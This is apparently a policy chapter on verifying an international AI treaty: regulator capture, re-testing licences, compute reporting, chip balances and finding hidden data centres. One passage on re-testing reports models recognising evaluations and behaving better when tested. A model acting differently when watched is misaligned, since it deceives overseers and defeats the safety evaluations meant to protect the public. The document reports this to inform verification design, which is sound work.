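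The Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. The report blamed Boeing's design and the FAA's oversight, and attributed the failure of oversight to "regulatory capture". Several of its findings closely match the stages of an AI licence.

In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training. A colleague authorized to represent the FAA agreed. The year before, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four of the FAA's authorized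 representatives at Boeing knew about the test, and the House Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

The FAA also exempted the 737 MAX from having to include a system that shows pilots which warnings to deal with first, which most newly certified aircraft have had since 1982. The FAA agreed with Boeing that adding it would be impractical and expensive. In other cases, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including on protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cable and on lightning protection for Boeing's 787.

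The case partly fits Carpenter and Moss's test. The safety rules define the public interest, and the growth in delegation was a clear shift. There is also good evidence of industry action, since Boeing argued for the exemption and FAA officials said that managers overruled experts at Boeing's request. Concealment better explains the failure over MCAS, because FAA staff could hardly have favoured Boeing by overlooking facts they had never learned. However, their reliance on Boeing for information made those facts easy to hide from them.

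Delegation also grew for other reasons. Only about 45 FAA employees, 24 of them engineers, oversaw Boeing's 1,500 representatives, and Congress had told the agency in 2012 to work with industry on its certification process. A larger office might have kept more of the work, so the case is partly about a regulator with too few staff, and nobody can say exactly how much of the shift Boeing caused. Pressure inside the company is easier to document. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt "undue pressure".

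Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and must check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots' reactions before delegating findings on critical systems. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificates for individual 737 MAX planes in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of this work to Boeing, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks. Earlier that year, it had renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years, from June 2025 through May 2028.

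The FAA said that sharing the job of issuing certificates with Boeing would free its inspectors to watch production more closely. If they do, the change could improve safety even though Boeing has more authority. An AI regulator could likewise improve safety by letting developers run routine tests while its own engineers examined the most dangerous capabilities. Other members would need to see how those engineers spent their time.

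### Approvals, conditions and job moves

Approving 20 applications out of 20 is little evidence that a regulator is lax if weak applicants drop out before a decision. They may read the rules and not apply, or withdraw after an informal talk with the regulator. A lax regulator that approves everything would approve all 20, but so might a strict one that approves every safe model and catches 90% of unsafe ones. The chance that the strict regulator does so depends heavily on how many of the 20 models are unsafe.

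| Chance that each application is for an unsafe model | Chance that a strict regulator approves all 20 | Chance that a lax regulator approves all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 100% |
| 25% | 0.6% | 100% |

The record is strong evidence of capture in the bottom row, but in the top row it cannot distinguish the two regulators. Outsiders rarely know which row applies, though they could make a better guess if the regulator published the applications that firms withdrew or had to change. A high refusal rate can also mislead. If Stigler is right, a captured regulator might refuse a dozen start-ups and approve, with little scrutiny, the two firms whose models are the most dangerous.

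The number of conditions per licence is also a rough guide. If it drops from twelve to four, the regulator may have become more lenient, or it may have moved eight standard conditions into rules that bind everyone. Comparing the conditions that technical staff recommended with those in the final licence is more informative. An auditor with access to the files could count how often managers removed a condition, and for which firms. The 737 MAX investigation found this kind of overruling at the FAA, where managers accepted designs that the agency's own experts had objected to.

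Officials who leave for industry are fairly easy to trace. Two experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues cited Cédric O, a former senior French official who had criticized the technology industry. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. Some interviewees did not think such moves were a major issue yet. Others expected more of them once rules were in force, because the people who wrote the first rules would be valuable to firms.

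Officials' moves to licensed firms are weak evidence of favoritism by themselves, because specialists often leave regulators for better pay. Repeated moves to one firm by officials who had handled its applications would be more suspicious, especially if those officials had granted it more waivers than their colleagues gave comparable applicants. A rule that makes officials wait a year or two before joining a firm they supervised would reduce the temptation to favor it, but might also discourage good engineers from working for the regulator.

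### A second opinion from another member

The best check on a licence would be for another member's evaluators to test the same model. Martin and Kelly, two contributors to the website Just Security, argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that outsiders can verify and independently audit constraints on frontier development. Some of the expertise already exists. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after release, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In May 2026 the institute agreed to work with its Australian counterpart on good practice in evaluation and to share findings. Cooperation like this would make re-testing easier, but it is still some way from one government checking another's licences.

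For a fair comparison, both teams need the same version of the model, similar tools and the same number of attempts, and the second team should not know the first team's results. One disagreement would mean little, since test results vary by chance, but a pattern would mean more. Suppose the home regulator finds less danger than the foreign team in nine models out of ten. If each team were equally likely to find less danger in each model, the home regulator would do so in nine or more only about 1% of the time.

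The foreign team might be the biased one. A rival government could exaggerate the danger to hold back a competitor, so using evaluators from two or three countries would be wise. Governments will also worry about secrets, and Trager and colleagues warn that states might try to use a monitoring organisation to obtain frontier labs' technology. For many tests of what a model can do, evaluators only need to send it questions and read its answers, without a copy of the weights. Tests that look inside the model require more access, which a home government could refuse for good security reasons.

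Re-testing works less well if the model can detect that it is being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. It disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that this undermines the evidence from evaluations and becomes harder to detect as models improve. Teams in two countries could both get reassuring results because the model detected both tests, so their agreement would be weak evidence of the home regulator's honesty.

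Inconclusive tests also help a regulator justify a licence it wants to grant. It can truthfully report that it found no proof of danger, and nobody can show that it was wrong. A cautious regulator with the same results could grant the licence for six months and require close monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists monitoring during use and incident investigations alongside audits before release, so a regulator has other tools when an audit is inconclusive.

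A regime could limit this freedom by making each regulator state, before testing starts, what it will do if the results are unclear. The regulator could still choose a lenient rule, but it would have to apply that rule to every applicant. If it then licensed its largest firm despite unclear results and demanded more tests from a smaller firm with similar results, other members could ask it to explain the difference.

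## Compute reports that lose coverage or accuracy

A regulator can only license the training runs it knows about, and in both designs it first learns about them from reports on compute. A government could therefore spare favoured firms from licensing by letting the reports lose coverage or accuracy, without changing the licensing law. Compute suits this reporting because people can count it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests measuring operations per second, memory, or the connections between devices. But somebody has to decide which chips and which uses to include in the total, and a member could change those decisions one at a time.

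### A reporting duty that ended in public

The United States had a reporting requirement of this kind for just under fifteen months. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to notify the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to describe their security, say who held the model's weights, and share the results of safety tests. Anyone with a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and total computing power. That threshold equals about 50,000 H100s at peak speed, or some 3,000 times the limit in the draft agreement.

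President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation was public, so detecting it required no inspection. It broke no international promise because the order was a domestic measure, but a treaty member that did the same would be openly defecting, and the other members could respond within days.

The order also let the Secretary of Commerce achieve much the same result less visibly, by redefining which models and clusters had to be reported. Raising the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations might have cut the number of reports to zero while the order stayed in force. Specialists would have noticed, but the public would have found a change in a technical threshold much harder to follow than a repeal.

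### From a firm's logs to an international total

Designers of AI agreements broadly agree that members should report on chips, though less on how much they should report. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals. Seven include a registry of where chips are, and five include reports on how firms use them. A full report might have four parts:

| Part of the report | Who has the original record | What outsiders could compare it with |
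|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The data centre's operator | Shipments recorded by chip makers and exporting countries |
| Location and owner of the chips | The operator, and the cloud company if that is a different firm | Building permits, company accounts, satellite images |
| Chip-hours by purpose | The developer that ran the jobs | Power and network measurements at the data centre |
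| Training runs above a FLOP threshold | The developer | Chip-hours reported for training, and the models the firm releases |

The firm sends its figures to the national authority, which checks some of them, adds them up and passes totals to the international body. Firms have a good reason to want only totals to leave the country, because a rival who saw the job logs could work out when the next model was due. But a national total can hide a prohibited training run. Suppose a member's 1,150,000 chips all run for a 90-day quarter, which makes about 2.5 billion chip-hours. A training run on 10,000 H100s for that whole quarter would be less than 1% of the total. At half of peak speed, it would reach nearly 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost eighty times the draft agreement's absolute limit.

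As a compromise, the national authority could keep the detailed logs and let the international body sample them. That body could then check the reported totals against some of the underlying records, which would be much better than having only the totals.

### How a report weakens

A member that wants to report less would probably find it easiest to start with definitions. A duty to report "AI chips" covers more than a duty to report "AI chips used for training", though chips used for other work can often be used for training too. Reports that count only the number of chips can also miss growth in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public data set from a research organisation, converts different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak rates of 8-bit operations. By that measure, one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. A member that retired 100,000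 H100s and installed 50,000 TPUv7s would halve its number of chips while raising its capacity by about 15%.

A country's share of the world's AI compute can depend on the unit used. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips, according to Epoch AI figures reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). A member could honestly report either figure, but switching units between reports would make its trend unreadable. A regime could prevent this by asking for both units in every report.

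Exemptions are harder to object to. A government might exempt university clusters, small operators or defence sites from reporting, each for a respectable reason, and after several years the exempt chips could be a large share of the total. Other members could judge that share more easily if each report gave the number of exempt chips, even if it gave nothing else about them.

Late reports are a bigger problem in AI than in most fields because computing capacity grows so quickly. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If a member's capacity grows at that pace, a 90-day-old figure shows about 75% of its current capacity, and a six-month-old figure shows about 55%. Even a government that keeps to the draft agreement's 90-day register will therefore have a well out-of-date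 figure just before each update. If it slips to yearly reports, each figure will cover less than a third of its capacity just before the next one is due.

Audits can lapse without visibly changing the reported figures. A firm whose logs passed inspection in March will probably still have decent logs in September, but after three years without an inspection, nobody, including the officials who pass the figures on, can tell whether they are still accurate. Every figure in the report should therefore appear with the date of its last audit, so that outsiders can at least see when audits have stopped.

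Responsibility for reporting compute is least clear when a developer in one country rents chips in another, perhaps from a cloud company based in a third. Such arrangements are common. OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI, and American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. If each government reports the chips in its own territory, the developer's home regulator may never learn how its largest firm trains its models. A rule that each government reports what its own firms use gives the host country little reason to inspect the data centre. If the rules don't clearly specify either approach, governments will report some compute twice and some not at all, and each can say in good faith that it thought the other was responsible.

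A workable rule might have the host report the chips and name the tenant, while the developer's home state reports the training runs and names the host. The two reports should then match. If a member had stopped asking its firms about foreign compute, hosts would repeatedly name those firms as tenants while the member reported no corresponding training runs.

### Thresholds that stay put

A report can also lose coverage while every definition stays the same, because training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then after two years a run just under a reporting threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that previously took nine times as much compute. To keep covering equally capable models, the threshold would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

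That rate is better treated as an assumption than as a measurement of progress in late 2026, and the result depends heavily on it. After two years, the factor would be four if the improvement were twofold each year, and 25 if it were fivefold. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that thresholds will have to fall over time, and say that the pace will determine how long current means of enforcement stay viable. A regime could measure the rate by asking developers each year how much compute they need to match a fixed set of test results.

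An initial compute threshold provides less safety margin than it seems to. Four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison cap training compute, at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. With training methods improving threefold a year, a run at the lowest cap would, in a little over six years, match a run at the highest cap today.

Meanwhile, the number of reports may well rise, because firms are buying more chips and more of their training runs will cross any fixed compute threshold. A minister could truthfully say that reports had doubled in two years, even if models as dangerous as those the threshold first covered were now trained below it and went unreported.

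Whether this counts as backsliding depends on what the treaty requires. If the treaty sets a fixed compute threshold and nobody changes it, every member still complies and the flaw is in the treaty. If the regime lowers the threshold and one government keeps the old one in its national law, that government is backsliding. A duty defined by capability would be more demanding, because each member would have to keep updating its own threshold to remain in compliance.

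### A balance of chips

The number of chips is the part of a report that outsiders can check most directly, in the same way that an accountant checks a warehouse. Take a member that submits these figures for one year:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Held at the start | 1,000,000 |
| Received during the year | + 300,000 |
| Retired during the year | − 50,000 |
| **Expected at the end** | **1,250,000** |
| Reported at the end | 1,150,000 |
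| **Unexplained** | **100,000** |

If the member's counts are accurate to within 2%, or 25,000 chips, counting errors cannot explain the gap, but there could still be an innocent reason. Chips take weeks or months to go from delivery to operation. If the 300,000 chips arrive evenly through the year and each waits two months, up to 50,000 could not yet be in operation at the end of the year. This is easy to test, because those chips should appear in the next report. Operators may also have thrown out broken chips without recording it, or sold some abroad. If none of this accounts for the gap, the remaining possibility is an undeclared site.

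The 2% error would hide a gap of 10,000 chips. That many H100s working together at half of peak speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. A chip balance is therefore a poor way to enforce a threshold as low as the one in the draft agreement, though it is good at revealing when an entire industry's worth of chips is missing.

Small gaps become easier to detect if they recur. Suppose 10,000 chips go missing every quarter. Each quarter's closing count is the next quarter's opening count, so adding up the balances cancels the intermediate counts and leaves only the first and last stocktakes and the records of deliveries and retirements. After three quarters the total gap is 30,000 chips, which is more than the error. But rapid growth in the stock can keep the gap hidden. If the stock grew from 1,000,000 to 3,300,000 chips in a year, a 2% error would be 66,000 chips, more than the 40,000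 lost over the year. Counting would have to become more accurate as the stock grew to keep the same gap visible.

The entry for chips received is useful because another country usually has a record of the same shipment. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that in 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods in transit that one country counts and the other doesn't, so the $3.2 billion difference isn't proof of smuggling, but it gives investigators a reason to look at that route. An AI regime could make such comparisons routine by requiring both exporters and importers to file the chips' serial numbers.

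### What an outside count can catch

Epoch AI has already built something close to an independent chip registry using only public information. It estimates sales from chip makers' earnings and analysts' reports, then assigns the chips to owners. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to specific companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

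Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Geopolitics of AI*, drawing on customs records, found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A compute registry could therefore cover most of the world's AI compute if a handful of firms reported to one national authority. It would also depend heavily on that authority, because accurate reports from other countries would make up for little of the loss if American reports deteriorated.

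The Epoch count is a limited check on a member's report, and Epoch AI discloses the limits. The count assigns rented compute to the cloud company that owns the chips and doesn't cover where the chips are. It excludes smuggled chips from its Chinese figures and doesn't include chips that makers have not sold. It counts most chips when the maker books the revenue, which can happen when a server assembler receives them, well before anyone switches them on. Its headline numbers are the middle of a range of estimates.

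Epoch AI has since filled in some of this. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) announced estimates of how much compute five leading developers use, whoever owns it. Epoch AI also estimated smuggling in two ways, from allegations of diverted shipments and from the resale market inside China. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then pass through that market, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and their ranges do overlap substantially. The data on location remain the weakest. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that by July 2026 Epoch AI's list of more than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, represented about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute.

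An outside count like this would catch a member that left a whole cloud company out of its report. It probably would not catch the 100,000 chips in the example above, because they are 8% of that member's stock and the count lists about a sixth of the world's chips under "other". But member governments can't weaken it by changing a definition, as they can with official figures.

### Checking what the chips were for

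Even a perfect inventory doesn't show how the chips are used. In November 2026 researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, published *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026). It proposes that frontier companies regularly report how they divide their compute between purposes such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would confirm that the compute they can see is divided as reported and that the company has no hidden compute.

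Dean and Larsen worked out the details a week later in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). A company would log every job with its chip type, chip-hours and owner, convert the chip-hours to a common unit, and sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable. It would then publish each category's share of compute, for instance every two weeks. In their example of a company that is not holding back, 64% of compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 19% goes to customers, and 7% sits idle, with small shares for safeguards and other research.

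A company under a limit on capabilities compute would want to label as much of that work as possible as something else, so the accuracy of its reports depends heavily on how projects are sorted. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute outside that category were mislabelled, and readers could recognise a mislabelled project from its description, the sample would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would drop to 45%. Repeating the draw every two weeks would quickly raise the chance of catching one.

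Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then, but this figure is not a measured accuracy. In the version posted on their organisation's blog, also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail".

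If the claim holds, and 6% means six percentage points of a company's compute, the method could distinguish a company using 64% for capabilities from one using 20%. It would work less well near a limit. Under the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean discuss, a company that reported exactly 15% might be using 21%, two fifths more than the cap allows.

The proposal is aimed at companies. It would start with the framework that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish, then move to channels with real liability, such as financial disclosures. It could also strengthen the first step of international reporting, when a national authority collects figures from a firm. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends moving from domestic to international limits if that is feasible. A backsliding government could still weaken the system by choosing an undemanding auditor,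 so other members would want a say in the choice.

Instruments at the data centre could reduce reliance on the auditor's honesty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, which would keep traces of what the chips ran. Two use devices outside the chips: network taps that read the data passing between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

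Power sensors come closest to checking whether a report's total is complete. A developer declares its jobs, and inspectors re-run parts of some of them to confirm that the developer described them correctly and reported the right amount of compute. Inspectors then compare the total compute for all declared jobs with the total that the power readings imply. If a data centre's declared jobs account for only 70% of the compute implied by its electricity use, the report has left something out, even if every declared job was genuine.

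Baker and colleagues aim to cover thousands of chips used for several months. That suits the largest training runs better than it suits a ceiling that 10,000 H100s can reach in 28 hours. They also expect that states could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress. The position was roughly the same in December 2026, when *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concluded that the technical tools were not ready to deploy.

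Whistleblower programmes need much less preparation, and they suit this form of backsliding well because many people handle a compute report between the data centre and the international body. Some of them will know that an exemption has grown or that nobody has audited the figures for years. Whether they report it will depend partly on who receives the complaint. A channel that ends at the national authority is of little use to an engineer reporting that the authority has stopped checking.

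## Large training runs that are never declared

Audits, job logs and power readings all depend on someone having declared the data centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) therefore treats unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres as separate violations. Inspectors can request the records of a forbidden run in a declared data centre, but if the data centre is also undeclared, other members must first find it, and the government that should help them may have built it.

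### Secret, tolerated or unnoticed

Suppose that in the regime's sixth year a foreign intelligence service finds an undeclared building with 20,000 AI chips inside. The host government may have built it for a secret project. Or a firm may have built it, either with officials knowing and keeping quiet or without any official noticing.

A secret state project is cheating. If it began before the country joined, it isn't backsliding, because the country never complied. If it began in the fifth year, it would meet the four conditions for backsliding once it had lasted a while, but calling it that would be misleading, because the country may supervise its private firms as well as ever. Giving the regulator more money and training would do nothing about a project run by its own government. A secret military project would not even break the rules of the IAIO design, which covers only civilian AI.

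Tolerating an undeclared run is backsliding if officials used to insist on declarations and have stopped. The first such run could be a lapse, or an honest disagreement about whether the run crossed the threshold. But an official who honestly thought it fell below the threshold would have no reason to keep it out of the files, and the excuse would be less believable by the third run.

A member can miss an undeclared training run without backsliding, because no search finds everything. It has backslid if it has let its search deteriorate, for example if its national agency could find 80% of undeclared sites in the first year but would now find only 30%. To test for this, a firm could leave one harmless cluster off the register with the international body's consent, and the body could time how long the national agency takes to find it.

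Nuclear diplomacy separates checks on what happens inside a state from checks between rival states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the first when it looks for civilian nuclear material that a country has diverted, and arms control treaties provide for the second. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) criticizes AI researchers for often conflating the two. An AI regime would need both, because a national regulator can help find a firm's undeclared training run but not one by its own government.

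### What a searcher can look for

Large AI data centres are easy to spot in satellite images. Epoch AI recognises them by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, and follows their construction from land clearing to finished roofs. A Google site in Nebraska has about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*.

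*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both ordinary and infrared satellite images as usable within a year. Infrared helps because chips that run and need cooling around the clock may keep a building's temperature within a narrow range. But satellites probably can't tell an AI data centre from any other data centre, and may confuse it with other industrial buildings. Finding a building also doesn't identify its users. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as acknowledging that even a perfect analysis may leave Epoch "in the dark about who uses it".

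Purchase records can point to a site that satellites miss. The chip balance and the count of chip owners can show that chips are missing, but not where they went. Baker and colleagues add that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so the suppliers of those components may know of a site that appears in no chip record.

People are another source of evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. That is few enough for an intelligence service to notice when a group of them drops out of public work. Scher, who is also the draft agreement's first author, suggests paying whistleblowers on the model of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum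 for whistleblowers and their families, which would probably matter more than money to someone reporting their own government's secret project.

Intelligence services would do much of the detection of undeclared training runs that other checks miss. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START let each side monitor the other with its own satellites and sensors, and forbade interference with them. An AI treaty could include the same terms, but Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

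### Ten megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer find it. The table gives their answers for sites that nobody is trying to hide. It also shows how long each site would take to complete training runs of two sizes if its chips ran at half their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Can satellites find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
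|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Rarely: its cooling plant looks like a hospital's or hotel's | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No: it has no distinctive exterior | 4 months | 32 years |

Cooling equipment distinguishes a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents from most buildings its size. The site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or chillers of a kind usually found on much larger ones. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings.

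The 10 MW figure rests on a single piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer (2025) that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four is a very small sample, and a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the size below which detection fails might be 4 MW or 9 MW.

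Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites the program found or how often it mistook an ordinary building for a data centre. That error rate matters in a national search because the United States has 5.9 million commercial buildings (Parshall, 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). A program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would give investigators 5,900 false leads.

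Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold comes from one study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. If a government or firm actively conceals its sites, they cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in twelve days, probably before the other members had agreed to inspect it. The best time to find such a site is during construction, which usually takes months or years.

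The amount of computing that fits under 10 MW will also grow, because satellites detect a site's cooling and newer chips produce less heat for the same work. Epoch AI projects that the Nebraska site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. 10 MW runs about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the site's present efficiency and would run nearly 23,000 at the projected efficiency. If a regime based its rules on what satellites can detect today, much more computing could go undetected within two years.

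### What the electricity grid adds

Below 10 MW, the most promising evidence is in electricity records, though researchers disagree about how much they reveal. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site drawing 0.1 MW would blend in with the many ordinary businesses that use that much. Parshall is more hopeful, because AI chips draw nearly the same power day and night while most businesses close in the evening. In one set of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts (kW), only six had such a flat profile. If the same share held for the roughly 492,000 US buildings that use that much power, inspectors would have about 3,700 to check. In a model of the national building stock, the number is below ten.

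Parshall estimates that the largest cluster the draft agreement would leave unregistered, with 16 H100s, draws about 26 kW including cooling, as much as 20 American households. Utilities already find loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that they did so at some 4,000 sites, each drawing 20–40 kW. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power it billed for, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

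Meter data will not settle every case, so Parshall also estimates how many random inspections would be needed to detect a hidden run. A developer that spread a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over clusters of 16 chips would need about 130 clusters to finish in two years. With 235,000 candidate sites in the United States, about 2,650 inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster in that time. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 clusters, so the same chance of detection would require about 24,000 inspections a year. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 a year. Both estimates assume that inspectors recognise the chips at every site that has them. If they overlooked them half the time, the regime would need about twice as many inspections.

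Parshall's method covers only power drawn from the grid and assumes that the measurements are honest, so it suits a government that wants to find firms' undeclared runs. It would help much less if officials tolerated a run, since they could ignore the data, and less still against a secret project in a country where the state owns the utility. Other members could at least count the inspections each member carries out. If a member carried out 3,000 a year when the regime began and carries out 200 now, its search has almost certainly got worse.

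### Experiments that need eight chips

The research that the draft agreement bans is much harder to find than a large training run. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100-equivalents is half the draft agreement's limit for an unregistered cluster, and 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of the amount at which a training run must be reported. Only the research ban would therefore make such an experiment illegal. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small.

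However, many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large model, and some of the most important ones bring different benefits at different scales. To test whether an idea improves a frontier model, researchers have to use more chips, which makes them easier to detect. A member that hid only its small experiments would accumulate promising but unproven ideas, which would still be valuable if the regime later collapsed.

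Because inspectors can learn so little from the chips, Scher's 28 ways of checking a research ban rely heavily on people and documents. At known AI companies, inspectors could work on site full time, as US nuclear regulators have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no banned research was under way. To protect trade secrets, an AI system could read the company's code and report to inspectors only whether it had found a violation. But inspectors would need to be sure that it had reviewed all of the code and that nobody had tricked it.

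Finding secret projects requires interviews, informants and search warrants, perhaps approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would by itself cut effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on researchers believing that their government will prosecute.

AI systems may soon do most AI research themselves. Scher expects this to both hinder and help monitoring. Anyone can copy an AI system, and a copy is harder to notice than a human researcher, but monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely. If the hindrance is greater than the help, interviews and informants will lose much of their value, because fewer people will know about any one project.

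### How much an alarm proves

An alarm from any of these methods is weaker evidence than it sounds, because secret projects are presumably rare. Suppose the chance that a member has one is 5%, that monitoring detects 80% of secret projects, and that it raises a false alarm for 10% of innocent members. In 1,000 such cases the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret project | 40 | 10 | 50 |
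| No secret project | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | **135** | **865** | **1,000** |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are real, so an alarm raises the chance of a secret project from 5% to about 30%. The absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1%. A 30% chance justifies a closer look but is weak grounds for sanctions. If a second method with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the chance would rise to 77%, provided that the two methods' errors were independent. The errors of a satellite image and an informant probably are, but those of two analyses of the same image are not.

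False alarms also accumulate. If the 10% rate applied to a yearly review, an innocent member would have a 65% chance of at least one false alarm within ten years. After several false alarms, governments would have grounds to doubt the next alarm, and a government with something to hide could cite the same grounds.

A lack of alarms is weaker evidence against a secret project when nobody is searching hard. If the detection rate fell from 80% to 20% while the false alarm rate stayed the same, a lack of alarms would lower the chance of a secret project only from 5% to 4.5%, even though the member's record would look as clean as before.

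The detection rate a regime needs depends on how much a government could gain by cheating. Under the rule Parshall uses, cheating is worthwhile when the chance of being caught is lower than gain ÷ (gain + penalty). If the gain equals the penalty, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter. If a government thinks a secret frontier model is worth nine times what it would lose if caught, the chance has to be at least 90%. This puts numbers on the argument Downs and colleagues make about deep agreements. A regime could respond by raising either the penalty or the number of inspections. Increasing the chance of detection from 95% to 99% would take only about 1.4 times as many inspections.

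### Inspecting only what a state declares

A planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would leave undeclared sites largely out of inspectors' reach. On 18 November 2026, the head of the IAEA called its inspection provisions "very satisfactory" (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). US lawmakers had not yet approved the deal. Saudi Arabia recently signed a Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement, which lets the IAEA inspect the nuclear facilities a country declares. It has not signed the Additional Protocol, which would also allow snap inspections at undeclared sites, and the deal does not include the protocol.

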